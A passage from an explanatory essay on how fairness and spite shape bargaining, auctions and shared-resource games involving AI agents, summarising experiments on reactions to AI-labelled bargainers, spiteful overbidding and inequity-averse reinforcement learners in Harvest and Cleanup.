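| 5 | −0.20* | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12* | +0.12* | +0.05 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15* | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17* | −0.01 |

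Neighbouring points on the rating scale are 0.67 apart, so even the largest change is less than a third of one step. A change that size would result if about three people in ten lowered their rating by one step.

Niszczota and Antoniou expected people to object more when a language model rejected offers than when a person did, since people usually think of machines as tools that should accept what they receive. They found no significant difference, overall or for any single offer. Ratings were slightly lower for a model that rejected very low offers than for a person who did, and the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, there is little sign that people object to an agent turning down a bad deal on someone's behalf.

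### Offers that are too generous

Across all offers, people found it more appropriate to reject a language model's offer than a person's, but the whole difference came from generous offers. People considered it more appropriate to reject 8 out of 10 from a language model than from a person, but no more appropriate to reject 2 out of 10. Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted that people would be stricter with language models that made stingy offers.

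Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike a machine being unfair to the person it represents, as when it offers 8 out of 10 and leaves that person only 2. This doesn't easily explain why people reject such offers, because a rejection leaves that person with nothing. Inequity aversion doesn't explain it either. In the Fehr–Schmidt function, a responder who accepts 8 has a utility of 8 − 6β, which is higher than the 0 from rejecting for any β below 1.33, and Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is below 1. People may instead see such an offer as a mistake that a decent person would not profit from, but the experiment did not ask for their reasons.

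The norm function above has no penalty for giving more than c*, so an agent that used it to predict people's judgements would miss this effect.

The result concerns what people approve of, and few may act on it. Someone may think it proper to turn down a machine's excessive offer and still take the money. In *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers*, a brain-imaging study of the ultimatum game, responders rejected 2.8% of offers of half or more, compared with 44% of lower ones. Borthakur and colleagues found that people rejected high offers from an AI less often than those from a person, the opposite of what the ratings suggest. Niszczota and Antoniou point out that their own participants judged a single game, while those in Borthakur's study made actual choices over repeated rounds.

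### What it costs to be labelled AI

A machine may get worse deals because of how it bargains or because people know it is a machine. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the effect of the label by having people make every decision. Their 2,234 participants in the United States bargained in groups of three. Each player saw the other two randomly labelled as Human or AI, and nobody knew their own label. Only 9% said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI players were real.

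Each group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. A deal became final once at least two players had held it for ten seconds. Points lost value as time passed. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, one of which determined each player's bonus.

In groups that contained both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 per round on average, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled Human. Players already favoured Humans in their opening offers. When Human-labelled players faced one opponent of each label, they offered 3.33 points to the Human and 2.39 to the AI, and asked for about 6.3 for themselves. AI-labelled players, who did not know that others saw them as AI, similarly offered 3.23 to the Human and 2.58 to the AI.

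| Average per round in mixed groups | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Earnings when included | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Earnings over all rounds | £0.879 | £0.725 |

Others left players labelled AI out of deals more often, but this accounted for only 29% of the earnings gap. The remaining 71% came from worse terms in the deals that included them. Even when all three players accepted a deal, those labelled AI earned about 12p less. Checking only that an agent is included in a deal would therefore miss most of its disadvantage. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, by contrast, women earned less than men mainly because others left them out.

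The gap was nearly twice as large when two of the three players had the Human label (22p) as when only one did (12p). It did not clearly shrink over ten rounds, even though people had time to see how each player behaved.

Godazgar and colleagues told half the groups that the AI players were independent agents, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI, so that a person would bear the loss. The gap was 16p for independent agents and 15p for delegates. The estimate is imprecise, and presenting the AI as a delegate could have reduced the gap by as much as 8p or increased it by 7p. Human-labelled players made a smaller distinction in their opening offers to delegates, but the researchers did not test whether this could be due to chance. The wording was also weak, since players who read "might have delegated" could not be sure that a particular person would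 lose money. The researchers cite other bargaining studies in which people responded more favourably once they understood that a person would benefit from the AI's earnings.

### Why people treat machines differently

People's objection to machine-made offers does not seem to be mainly that the person using the machine is taking advantage of someone while avoiding the blame. If it were, they should object most to low offers. In the dictator experiment, approval did fall more for splits that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient. But the even split, which takes advantage of nobody, lost almost as much approval as any other. (The rating for giving nothing fell less, perhaps because it was already low.) People also did not consider it more appropriate to reject a low ultimatum offer because a machine had made it.

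Part of the drop may come from a dislike of letting a machine decide at all, which would explain the lower rating for the even split. But participants in the ChatGPT experiment rated open delegation slightly above the neutral point for appropriateness, so any such dislike was not strong or general.

People may also disapprove of a machine's decision without knowing whom to punish for it. *AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments with 2,425 people, who blamed an AI less than a person for unfair behaviour. After receiving an unfair amount from an AI, they were also less willing to pay to punish an unfair person in a later, unrelated decision. This could explain why participants judged low splits by a language model more harshly but did not think that people should reject them more often. The experiments also suggest that an unfair agent can make people less likely to enforce fairness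 among themselves, an effect that isn't reflected in the earnings of the agent or the other party.

Beliefs about how machines behave clearly matter in some cases. In the planet game, both players want to name the same planet, so neither can exploit the other and there is nothing to divide unfairly. Yet the share of people who named the most common planet fell from 69% to 60% when they played with ChatGPT, probably because they were less sure what it would choose.

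In the trust game, receivers returned less when ChatGPT had made the sender's decision, which increased the average gap between receiver and sender from 2.9 to 3.3 units. Beliefs about the sender's behaviour cannot explain this, because receivers decided how much to return on the assumption that the sender had already trusted them. One possible reason is that trust from a machine seems less kind, but Dvorak and colleagues found no significant change in their overall measure of reciprocity. Participants also said that they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person. In Fehr–Schmidt terms, people seem to have a lower β towards someone represented by a machine, so being ahead bothers them less. Their α does not seem to fall, since the lowest offers they would accept from ChatGPT were no lower than from a person.

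As Godazgar and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment with labels cannot separate these motives. A player who opens by offering an AI 2.39 points may think it deserves less, or may expect it to accept less. Researchers could remove the second motive by telling proposers in advance the lowest amount each opponent would accept, and making that amount the same for both labels.

People probably do not always value machines less, either. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) expected more discrimination against AI agents than against people, but found that participants distributed resources to both in similar ways. Their choices depended more on whether the other agent's decisions matched their own than on whether the agent was an AI or a person. Godazgar and colleagues also cite experiments in which the difference between AI and human partners was smaller or undetectable, for example when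 the AI acted fairly or when groups shared norms of cooperation.

### Making and receiving offers as a machine

The evidence gives designers more reason to worry about the offers an agent receives than about those it makes. An agent would lose very few deals because of the 0.05-unit rise in the lowest acceptable offer. The selfish agent in the earlier example offers 40%, and it would earn more by offering half only if more than one person in six rejected 40% because it came from a machine. The results from Dvorak and colleagues suggest a much smaller effect. Borthakur and colleagues found more rejections of low offers, so an agent that offers well below 40% may lose more deals because it is a machine.

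Changing the agent's preferences can only partly solve the problem. People rated even the fairest split in the dictator game lower when a language model chose it. Offering more than half does not seem to help, because people then find rejection more appropriate. People still rated the even split highest, so it is the best division for a designer who wants people to approve of an agent's decisions.

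An agent that accepts any positive offer would do badly if people make lower opening offers to machines. Niszczota and Antoniou found little objection to machines rejecting offers, so a designer may be able to let an agent hold out for a better one. But nobody in the group bargaining experiment knew that they had the AI label, so Godazgar and colleagues could not test whether an agent that expected low offers could overcome the disadvantage by bargaining.

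Designers could also avoid the penalty by not disclosing that an agent is involved. In the ChatGPT experiment, people delegated 41% of their decisions when opponents could not tell and 38% when they could, which suggests that some anticipated the reaction. But hiding the agent would withhold information that clearly affects how the other party wants to bargain, and the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of AI-generated content. Dvorak and colleagues recommend combining transparency with measures that increase trust, such as rigorous independent testing.

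Designers need to test agents under the conditions in which people will meet them. Lewis and colleagues tested agents on people who did not know they were negotiating with machines. The agents might have received worse offers if those people had known.

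## Where do self-interest and social preferences lead in auctions?

An agent that bargains with people has to guess which offers they will refuse. In an auction it may not have to guess, because the rules decide who gets the item and at what price. In one common kind of auction, a self-interested agent's best bid doesn't depend on what the other bidders want, believe or consider fair. The people bidding against it often depart from the self-interested bid, and some of them do so to make a rival pay more.

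### Why a self-interested bidder bids its value

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder gets the item and pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey described this auction in 1961, and eBay has used a similar rule.

Suppose an item is worth $60 to an agent. If the highest rival bid is $50, the agent gains $10 by winning, whether it bids $51 or $500. If the highest rival bid is $70, the agent can win only by paying $10 more than the item is worth to it. A bid of $60 gives the agent the best result in both cases, because it wins in the first and loses in the second.

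A bid of $55 would change the result only if the highest rival bid were between $55 and $60, and the agent would then miss a profitable purchase. A bid of $65 would change it only if the highest rival bid were between $60 and $65, and the agent would then lose money. No other bid does better than $60, so game theorists call bidding one's value a weakly dominant strategy.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder gains only by bidding less than its value. How much less depends on how it expects the others to bid. With two self-interested bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each bids half its value in equilibrium. In an English auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and a self-interested bidder drops out when the price reaches its value.

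### Why a spiteful bidder bids more

The case for bidding one's value depends on losing bidders not caring what the winner pays. In a second-price auction, a losing bid can set that price. Suppose an agent values an item at $60 and its rival values it at $100. If both bid their values, the rival wins and gains $40. If the agent bids $90 instead, the rival gains only $10 and the agent still pays nothing. But if the rival then bids between $60 and $90, the agent wins and pays more than the item is worth to it.

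Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, modelled bidders who dislike a rival's gain. Their motive may be envy or commercial advantage. For example, when governments sell radio frequencies, a company may benefit if its competitors overpay and have less money left for other licences.

Felix Brandt, Tuomas Sandholm and Yoav Shoham published a version of the model in 2007, in which a bidder maximises

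(1 − α) × own gain − α × rival's gain

This α measures spite and is not the α in the Fehr–Schmidt function. Morgan and colleagues give the bidder's own gain a weight of 1, so a spite of 1/3 on their scale equals an α of 0.25 here.

Take two equally spiteful bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let B(v) be the bid of someone who values the item at v, and B′(v) the rate at which bids rise with value. If one of them raises her bid by a penny, two things can happen:

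- The rival has a higher value and still wins, but pays a penny more. The probability of this is 1 − v, and it is worth α pennies to her.
- The rival's bid was almost the same as hers, and she now wins instead of him. She pays B(v), which is more than the item is worth to her. The rival has about the same value, so he would have made the same loss. Her own loss has a weight of 1 − α and the rival's avoided loss a weight of α, so winning makes her worse off by the full B(v) − v. The extra penny wins against 1/B′(v) pennies' worth of additional rival values.

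At the best bid, the benefit and the cost are equal:

α(1 − v) = [B(v) − v] / B′(v)

The straight line that satisfies this for every v is

B(v) = (v + α) / (1 + α)

With α = 0.25, a bidder who values the item at 0.6 bids 0.85/1.25 = 0.68, and one who values it at 0 bids 0.2. A bidder who values it at 1 bids 1, because no rival can value the item more and so she can't raise a winner's price. If α is zero, everyone bids their value.

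*Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) gives formulas for the equilibrium bids in the main auction types. In a first-price auction with α = 0.25, the two bidders bid 57% of their values instead of 50%. The table uses these formulas to compare average results.

| Average result with two bidders | Both self-interested | Both spiteful (α = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's revenue, second-price auction | 0.333 | 0.467 |
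| Each bidder's gain, second-price auction | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| Seller's revenue, first-price auction | 0.333 | 0.381 |
| Each bidder's gain, first-price auction | 0.167 | 0.143 |

When bidders are equally spiteful, the one with the higher value still wins, so their spite moves money from the bidders to the seller without reducing the total gain. In the second-price auction, a person who sends a spiteful agent to bid against another spiteful agent loses 40% of what they would have gained without spite.

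If one bidder is more spiteful than the other, the item can go to the bidder who values it less. Sharma and Sandholm found that in equilibrium the more spiteful bidder acts as if she were even more spiteful than she is, and the less spiteful bidder acts as if she were less so. If their spite is 0.3 and 0.1 on the scale that Morgan and colleagues use, then in a second-price auction the more spiteful bidder bids 0.69 for an item she values at 0.60 and beats a rival who values it at 0.65 and bids 0.67. The second-price auction also does not always raise the most revenue for the seller. If spite is 0.9 and 0.1, average revenue is 0.49 in the second-price auction and 0.63 in the first-price auction.

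### Do people overbid out of spite?

People often bid more than an item is worth to them in second-price auctions, but they could do so by mistake or because they enjoy winning. If they overbid out of spite, they should do so most when they know that a rival values the item more, since they can then raise the price the rival pays with less risk of winning.

Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), in *Asymmetric information about rivals’ types in standard auctions*, tested this with groups of four students. In each of 30 rounds, each student bid three times with the same value, between 0 and 100 points. Students first knew only their own value, then also one rival's, and finally everyone's. They saw the results only at the end of the round. Forty students took part in the second-price auctions.

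| What bidders knew | Bid exactly their value | Bid more than their value | Seller's average revenue | Item did not go to the highest-value bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own value | 77.3% | 14.5% | 56.3 | 9.6% |
| Own value and one rival's | 66.4% | 21.7% | 58.6 | 11.9% |
| All values | 58.4% | 25.1% | 60.7 | 14.5% |

A self-interested bidder would ignore this information. But the share of bidders who overbid rose from 14% to 32% among those who learned that the one rival they could see had a higher value. It did not rise among those who learned that the rival had a lower value. Of the overbids against a higher-value rival, 90% were no higher than the rival's value, and 19% were exactly one point below it. Someone who mainly wanted to win would have had to bid more.

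Bids below value became less common with practice, which suggests that many were mistakes, but overbidding did not. In a questionnaire afterwards, 24 of the 40 students said they had overbid, and half of those explained, unprompted, that they wanted to reduce the winner's earnings.

Nishimura, Cason and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*, found a similar difference in Japan. Two bidders knew that one of them valued the item at 700 yen and the other at 800. In second-price auctions, the low-value bidders overbid 47% of the time and the high-value bidders 20%. When bidders knew only their own values, their average bids were within 1% of value.

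That last result does not fit the model by Morgan and colleagues, in which spiteful bidders overbid whether or not they know the rival's value. Nishimura and colleagues suggest a model in which spite is a response to how the other bidder behaves. The high-value bidder can punish an overbidder by bidding less than 800 yen, so that the overbidder may win and pay more than the item is worth to her. In their experiment, high-value bidders did bid below their value more often than above it. Their model also predicts less extreme overbidding in English auctions, because a high-value bidder can see that the other has stayed in past 700 yen and can then drop out. Low-value bidders were willing to go to 750 yen or more about 34% of the time in the sealed auction and 22% in the English one.

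Nishimura and colleagues also describe a 2008 experiment by David Cooper and Hanming Fang, who gave two bidders rough information about each other's values. Overbidding was consistent with both spite and a desire to win, so the experiment does not show which matters more.

*Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012) reports an experiment in which bidders could act spitefully without risk. Forty-eight students in Maastricht each took part in 16 two-stage second-price auctions. After the first stage, everyone saw the highest bid and then submitted a final bid, which could not be lower than their first. A student who didn't want to win could therefore raise the winner's price and be sure of losing. Losers could buy an identical item at a fixed price afterwards, so they often had no reason to win the auction.

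The students tended to do either nothing or as much damage as possible. Nearly 70% of the bids that were not meant to win either left the price unchanged or were one point below the highest bid. Of the 45 students who had a chance to be spiteful, 13 did the maximum damage at least half the time and 14 did none at least half the time. The amount of money the winner stood to lose made no detectable difference.

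A bidder who has decided to lose earns the same from any losing bid, so some of these students might have picked a number without thinking about the winner. Kimbrough and Reiss reply that bids picked this way would have been spread evenly below the highest bid, and the actual bids were not. The experiment shows how many people will harm a stranger when it costs them nothing, but an agent's designer would also want to know how many will pay to do it.

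### Risk aversion, the wish to win and the seller

Economists usually explain high bids in first-price auctions by risk aversion. A bidder who raises her bid gives up some profit for a better chance of winning, which appeals to someone who dislikes risk. Results from Andreoni and colleagues support this explanation. In their first-price auctions, bids were somewhat higher than the risk-neutral prediction when bidders did not know all their rivals' values. When bidders knew them all, the highest-value bidder's bid followed the second-highest value almost exactly, as the theory predicts.

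Morgan and colleagues point out that risk aversion cannot explain overbidding in a second-price auction. Bidding one's value is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the other bidders do, so a bidder who cares only about her own gain cannot reduce her risk by bidding more.

In first-price auctions, risk aversion and spite both raise bids, so they are hard to separate. In *Spite vs. risk*, Kirchkamp and Mill (2019) therefore looked for an auction in which the two have opposite effects. In a second-price all-pay auction, both bidders pay the lower of the two bids, but only the higher bidder gets the prize. Risk-averse people should bid less, because they may pay and get nothing. Spiteful people should bid more unless they value the prize very highly.

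The study had 244 participants, recruited in Jena, some for the all-pay auction and some for an ordinary first-price auction. In the all-pay auction, people bid more than the self-interested prediction unless they valued the prize highly. Adding spite to the model improved its fit significantly, and adding risk aversion did not improve it at all. In the first-price auction, risk aversion seemed to explain the bids better than spite.

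Identifying who is spiteful is harder. Kirchkamp and Mill measured spite with a questionnaire, a version of Kimbrough and Reiss's auction, and choices between fixed divisions of money. The three measures were barely related. In the choices between divisions, only 18% of people reduced the other person's payoff, and 12% gave up money to do so. A designer could not rely on any one of these tests to predict how a particular person will bid.

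Auction experiments usually have no human seller, and the money goes back to the experimenter. This could affect bids because a higher price hurts the winner and helps the seller. If the seller were a person, a bidder who dislikes everyone else's gains would have less reason to raise the price, and might bid her value. In *Does the absence of human sellers bias bidding behavior in auction experiments?*, Bartling, Gesche and Netzer (2017) compared second-price auctions with and without a human seller and detected no systematic effect on overbidding. Bidders seem to compare themselves with each other and largely ignore the seller.

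### An auction that gives spite nothing to work on

A seller who wants people to bid their values could try to change the rules so that bidders cannot affect each other's earnings. Bartling and Netzer (2014) designed and tested such an auction in *An Externality-Robust Auction*. The highest bidder wins and pays her own bid, as in a first-price auction. Every bidder, including losers, also receives a bonus that depends only on her own bid.

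In the experiment, two people bid for an item that each valued at a whole number of points from 1 to 100, with every number equally likely. The bonus is 12.25 points for a bid of 50, 31.6 for a bid of 80 and 49.5 for a bid of 100. Raising a bid by one point increases the bonus by about the probability that the rival bids less.

Suppose someone values the item at 80. If she bids 80, she makes no profit on the item and keeps the bonus of 31.6. If she bids 70, she makes a profit of 10 when she wins. She wins about 70% of the time, so her average profit is 7 points. But her bonus falls by 7.45 points, so she does better by bidding 80. If the rival bids his value too, he also makes no profit on the item, and his bonus depends only on his own bid. Her bid therefore cannot change his earnings, whether she is spiteful or generous.

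Bartling and Netzer recruited 272 people in Zurich. Each person bid in 24 rounds under one of the two sets of rules, against either a person or a computer.

| Average bid minus value, in points | Against a person | Against a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Externality-robust auction | −0.4 | 0.1 |

In the second-price auction, the computer repeated bids people had made in earlier sessions, so the only difference was whether another person would lose money. Overbidding fell by more than half, which is good evidence that much of it came from spite. The remaining 1.9 points must have another cause. People who spent more of their own money to win a contest with no prize also bid more against the computer, so some of them may have enjoyed winning.

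The new rules did not make the auction more efficient. The person with the higher value won 90.1% of the time, compared with 89.3% in the second-price auction. Bids were correct on average but varied more, probably because under the new rules bidding one's value is best only if the other bidder does the same.

The seller also earned less, 34.0 points per auction instead of 38.0, although the difference was only marginally significant. Sellers who care only about revenue have little reason to stop bidders from spending money to hurt each other. But they would benefit from the new rules if bidders owned shares in each other's companies, because such bidders tend to bid too little.

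To set the bonus, the seller has to know how likely each value is. If high values are rare, the bonuses have to be large, and the seller can lose money when several bidders have high values. The second-price auction doesn't require any of this information.

### When competition makes fairness irrelevant

Spite changes auction prices because a losing bidder can affect what the winner pays. In the market game that Fehr and Schmidt analysed, even people who care about fairness cannot act on that concern.

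Suppose two proposers each offer a responder a share of $10, and she can accept only the higher offer. Both proposers dislike inequality, with a Fehr–Schmidt weight of 0.6 on being behind and 0.3 on being ahead. The proposer whose offer loses gets nothing, while the other two people share $10. The function averages over those two people, so the loser's utility is −(0.6/2) × 10 = −3, however they divide the money.

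A proposer who wins has a utility of 4.25 with an offer of $5, 2.80 with $6 and −1.55 with $9. Losing gives −3, so each proposer prefers to outbid the other. If they can raise their offers in small enough steps, the responder ends up with nearly everything.

People accepted such splits in the four-country experiment mentioned earlier, but that does not show that they considered the splits fair. The losing proposers could not veto a split, and the responder, who could, benefited from it.

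So a designer who makes one of several competing proposers fair-minded would probably change the outcome very little. A market organiser who wants a more even split would achieve more by limiting prices than by changing one bidder's preferences.

### When the same bidders meet again

Self-interest can cause problems for a seller when an auction is repeated, even if each auction works as intended. Suppose a company sells two hours of computing time each day to four bidders, who each want one hour and value it at $10, $8, $6 and $5. The two highest bidders win and both pay the highest losing bid, which extends the second-price rule to two items. If everyone bids their value, the price is $6 and the company earns $12 a day.

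The two weaker bidders lose every day and get nothing from the auction, even though their bids raise the price the seller receives. If bidding takes any time or money, they will eventually leave. With only two bidders left for two hours, there is no losing bid, and the price falls to zero unless the seller has set a minimum.

The company could set a minimum price of $6, if it knew enough about the bidders to choose that number. It could also give priority to people who have lost many times. If the $6 bidder gets an hour instead of the $8 bidder every fifth day, the total value of the hours falls by $2 on that day, or 40 cents a day on average. In return, the $6 bidder may stay in the auction and keep the price at $6. But a rule like this gives bidders a reason to lose on purpose when an hour matters little to them.

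Bidding programs that learn from experience can also lower the seller's revenue by settling on low bids. Suppose two of them value an item at $10 and bid in whole dollars in a first-price auction. If both bid $1, they win equally often and average $4.50 each. Either could bid $2 and earn $8, but the other would soon learn to bid more too. If this continued until both bid $9, they would average only 50 cents each. Programs that return to low bids after such a climb earn much more.

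The economists Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz simulated simple learning programs of this kind in 2022. Without being designed to cooperate, the programs often settled on low bids in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions. A program facing a bid of $1 in a second-price auction can bid its full $10 and still pay only $1, so it has no reason to bid less. Competition in the first-price auctions also increased when the programs learned after each auction what bid would have been enough to win. Both remedies change the auction without making the bidders less selfish.

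### Which social preferences help?

How an agent's concern for others changes its bid depends on whom it cares about. The table shows an agent in a second-price auction against one rival, who bids his value. Each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Each agent that cares about others gives its own gain a weight of 0.75.

| What the agent cares about besides its own gain | Its bid for an item worth $60 | Agent's average gain | Rival's average gain | Seller's average revenue |
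|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 | $16.70 | $16.70 | $33.30 |
| Lowering the rival's gain (weight 0.25) | $70 | $15.60 | $9.40 | $40.60 |
| Raising the rival's gain (weight 0.25) | $40 | $14.80 | $27.80 | $22.20 |
| Raising the rival's gain and the seller's revenue (0.25 each) | $60 | $16.70 | $16.70 | $33.30 |

The spiteful agent bids $70 here rather than $68 because its rival isn't spiteful. It gives up about $1 per auction on average and costs the rival about $7. That could make commercial sense for a company trying to weaken a competitor, but it also means the agent sometimes buys an item the rival values more.

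An agent that is kind to its rival lowers its bids on purpose, which hurts the seller more than the learning programs' lack of competition might suggest. The seller loses a third of its revenue, and the total gain falls from $66.70 to $64.80 because the item more often goes to the bidder who values it less. An agent that cares equally about the rival and the seller avoids both problems. A higher price takes from the rival exactly what it gives the seller, so the agent has no reason to influence the price and bids what the item is worth to it, just as a self-interested agent would.

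In a second-price auction, inequity aversion can work like spite. Suppose a rival values the item at $100. A losing agent that compares itself only with the rival is $40 behind if it bids $60 and $10 behind if it bids $90, so it has a reason to bid more than its value. If it also counts the seller's revenue, the rival and the seller share $100 whatever the price, as in the market game, and raising the price no longer reduces the inequality it is averse to. A designer who gives an agent a Fehr–Schmidt utility for bargaining should therefore include the seller in the comparison before letting the agent bid in a second-price auction, or have it bid its value.

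## What happens when self-interested learners share a resource?

When agents share a fishery or a water supply, their choices affect how much will be left to share later, whereas bids in an auction affect who gets an item and what it costs but not the item itself. Researchers study shared resources by letting agents learn in small simulated worlds, where groups of self-interested agents often end up with far less than they could have had.

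The agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. Nobody tells it how to behave, so what it learns depends on what it is rewarded for.

### Two worlds with apples

Much of this research uses two games called Harvest and Cleanup. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the versions that later work builds on. Five agents move around a grid, and each sees only the 15-by-15 area around it. Each apple is worth 1 point. Agents can also fire a beam that deducts 50 points from the agent it hits and 1 point from the agent that fires it.

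In Harvest, apples regrow only if other apples are nearby. On each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing an apple if at least three apples are within two squares. The chance is 2% with two apples nearby, 0.5% with one and zero with none.

Suppose four apples form a small square, far from any others. An agent that picks one apple at a time, waiting about 20 steps for it to grow back, can pick about 50 apples in a game of 1,000 steps. An agent that picks all four at once gets 4 points, and nothing grows there again.

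In Cleanup, apples grow in a field away from a river that fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and they stop growing when it covers 40% of the river. The game starts in that state, so nobody gets an apple until someone cleans. Cleaning earns no points, and the apples go to whoever is in the field. This resembles the public goods game that people play in experiments, except that contributors give up harvesting time instead of money.

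### How self-interested agents ruin both

At the start of training in Harvest, agents move roughly at random and pick few apples, so the apples keep growing. They soon learn to head straight for the nearest apple, because each one earns a point immediately. Once all five agents have learned this, they strip whole areas bare.

An agent that leaves the last apple in a patch will probably lose it to another agent, so training gives it little reason to hold back. The loss from picking that apple is also hard to learn from, because it is spread across all five agents and comes from apples that don't grow back, perhaps hundreds of steps later. Even an agent that predicted the collapse perfectly would gain little from restraint if the others took what it left.

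In Cleanup, an agent that happens to clean the river makes apples grow in the field it has just left. The agents in the field eat them, which strengthens their habit of staying there. The cleaner gets few or no apples, so it learns to go back to the field too. The river then fills with waste, and apples stop growing for all the agents.

*Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) reports that self-interested agents ended up with about 0 points per game in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what a group gets if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), agents built on language models cleaned the river at first but increasingly left the cleaning to others in later trials.

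Groups of self-interested agents can recover in versions of Harvest where the beam temporarily removes a rival from the game instead of fining it. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, describe this recovery, the last phase of learning, as a move to more sustainable harvesting. *Gossip Agents* (2026) instead attributes it to agents learning to remove each other, which lets the apples regrow because fewer agents are left to pick them.

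A group's total can therefore be high because some of its members get nothing. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a similar problem in Harvest, where totals are very high if one agent never learns to collect apples. The researchers discarded such runs, as Hughes and colleagues had done, so the published averages cover only groups in which every agent learned to collect apples.

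### Adding inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues wanted agents to cooperate without being told to clean or hold back. Rewarding every agent for the group's total can fail, because an agent may do nothing and still be rewarded for what the others do. They gave each agent a reward based on the Fehr–Schmidt function, which subtracts one penalty for earning less than others (weight α) and another for earning more (weight β).

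That function compares final payoffs, but apples arrive one at a time. If one agent eats an apple now and another eats one on the next step, a step-by-step comparison would put each of them ahead in turn. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals that fade over time. The total for agent i at step t is

eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is the reward the agent has just received, γ is how much the agent values a reward one step later relative to one now, and λ sets how quickly past rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the total when the agent eats it, and counts for 0.9 one step later and 0.35 after ten steps. Each agent learns from its latest reward minus the two penalties, which are calculated from the running totals instead of final payoffs. Every agent could see everyone's running total at every step.

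The values that worked best were α = 5 and β = 0.05. They aren't directly comparable to Nunnari and Pozzi's averages for people, which are both below 0.5, because the agent's penalty is subtracted again on every step that a gap lasts. With a γλ of 0.9, a lead of one apple over everyone else adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 over time, so the agent loses half a point in total with a β of 0.05. If it is one apple behind everyone else, it loses 50 points with an α of 5.

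The two weights had almost opposite effects in the two games.

| Preference | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being ahead (β) | Large improvement, but most of the group must have it | Small improvement when all five agents have it |
| Dislike of being behind (α) | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent in five has it |

Hughes and colleagues present the returns as learning curves, in which the self-interested agents do badly in both games. The baselines of 0 and 400 points come from later experiments with the same two games. In those experiments, agents that shared a reward function produced by simulated evolution did as well as agents with the hand-written inequity aversion, so inequity aversion is not the only way to get agents to cooperate in these games.

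### Why β helps in Cleanup and α in Harvest

Suppose an agent in Cleanup has a running total of 4 while the other four have nothing. With a β of 0.05, it loses 0.2 points on every step. If it cleans the river, its total falls and the others' totals rise as new apples grow, so the penalty shrinks. The agent can learn this quickly by trial and error. In groups where all five agents had this penalty, two cleaned consistently and the group earned a large return.

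β works only if enough agents have it, because a free-rider surrounded by free-riders is not ahead of anyone. Suppose a free-rider earns d, a cooperator earns c, and a share s of a large group cooperates. The free-rider is then ahead of the average by s(d − c), so its penalty is βs(d − c), which is zero when nobody cooperates. A few guilty agents also end up working for the rest, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that such agents are easy to exploit.

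α does not help in Cleanup because the agent that cleans is usually the one that falls behind, so the penalty makes cleaning even less attractive. The cleaner can fine the agents in the field, but a fine doesn't teach them that they should have been at the river.

In Harvest, by contrast, agents only have to stop stripping patches of apples. An agent that falls behind while others strip a patch can fine them immediately, and they learn to avoid doing it. Fining is worthwhile for the agent that is behind. In a two-player game, an agent with an α of 5 that is two apples behind loses 10 points on every step, while fining its rival takes away 1 of its own points once. β is less useful in Harvest because an agent's lead depends on where apples happen to be, which changes quickly and has little to do with how carefully the agent has harvested.

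Timing seems to be an important part of the explanation. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared in both games. If the agents had only needed a reason to care about each other, later penalties might still have helped. The penalties appear to work as an early warning, by immediately punishing behaviour whose real harm comes much later.

The improvement in Harvest is also smaller than you would expect from the number of surviving apples. Each fine takes 51 points from the group, as much as it gains from 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues found that fines used up a huge amount of what the group had collected.

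### Social value orientation as an angle

Inequity aversion gives an agent no direct reason to want others to have more. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a more flexible reward based on social value orientation, the balance between one's own payoff and others'. They expressed the current balance as an angle:

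θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

If an agent has 3 points and the others average 3, the angle is 45°. If the others average 1, it is about 18°. It is 0° if only the agent has anything and 90° if only the others do. Each agent has a target angle θ* and learns from

U = r − w × |θ* − θ|

where r is its own reward and w is the weight on missing the target. As in the inequity-averse agents, the rewards in the angle are smoothed over time.

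McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in randomly drawn groups of five. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The Harvest game had separate patches of apples that could each die out permanently. Equality is 1 if every agent earns the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

| Population | Average target | Group's points, Harvest | Equality, Harvest | Group's points, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup |
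|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same target | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Same target | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
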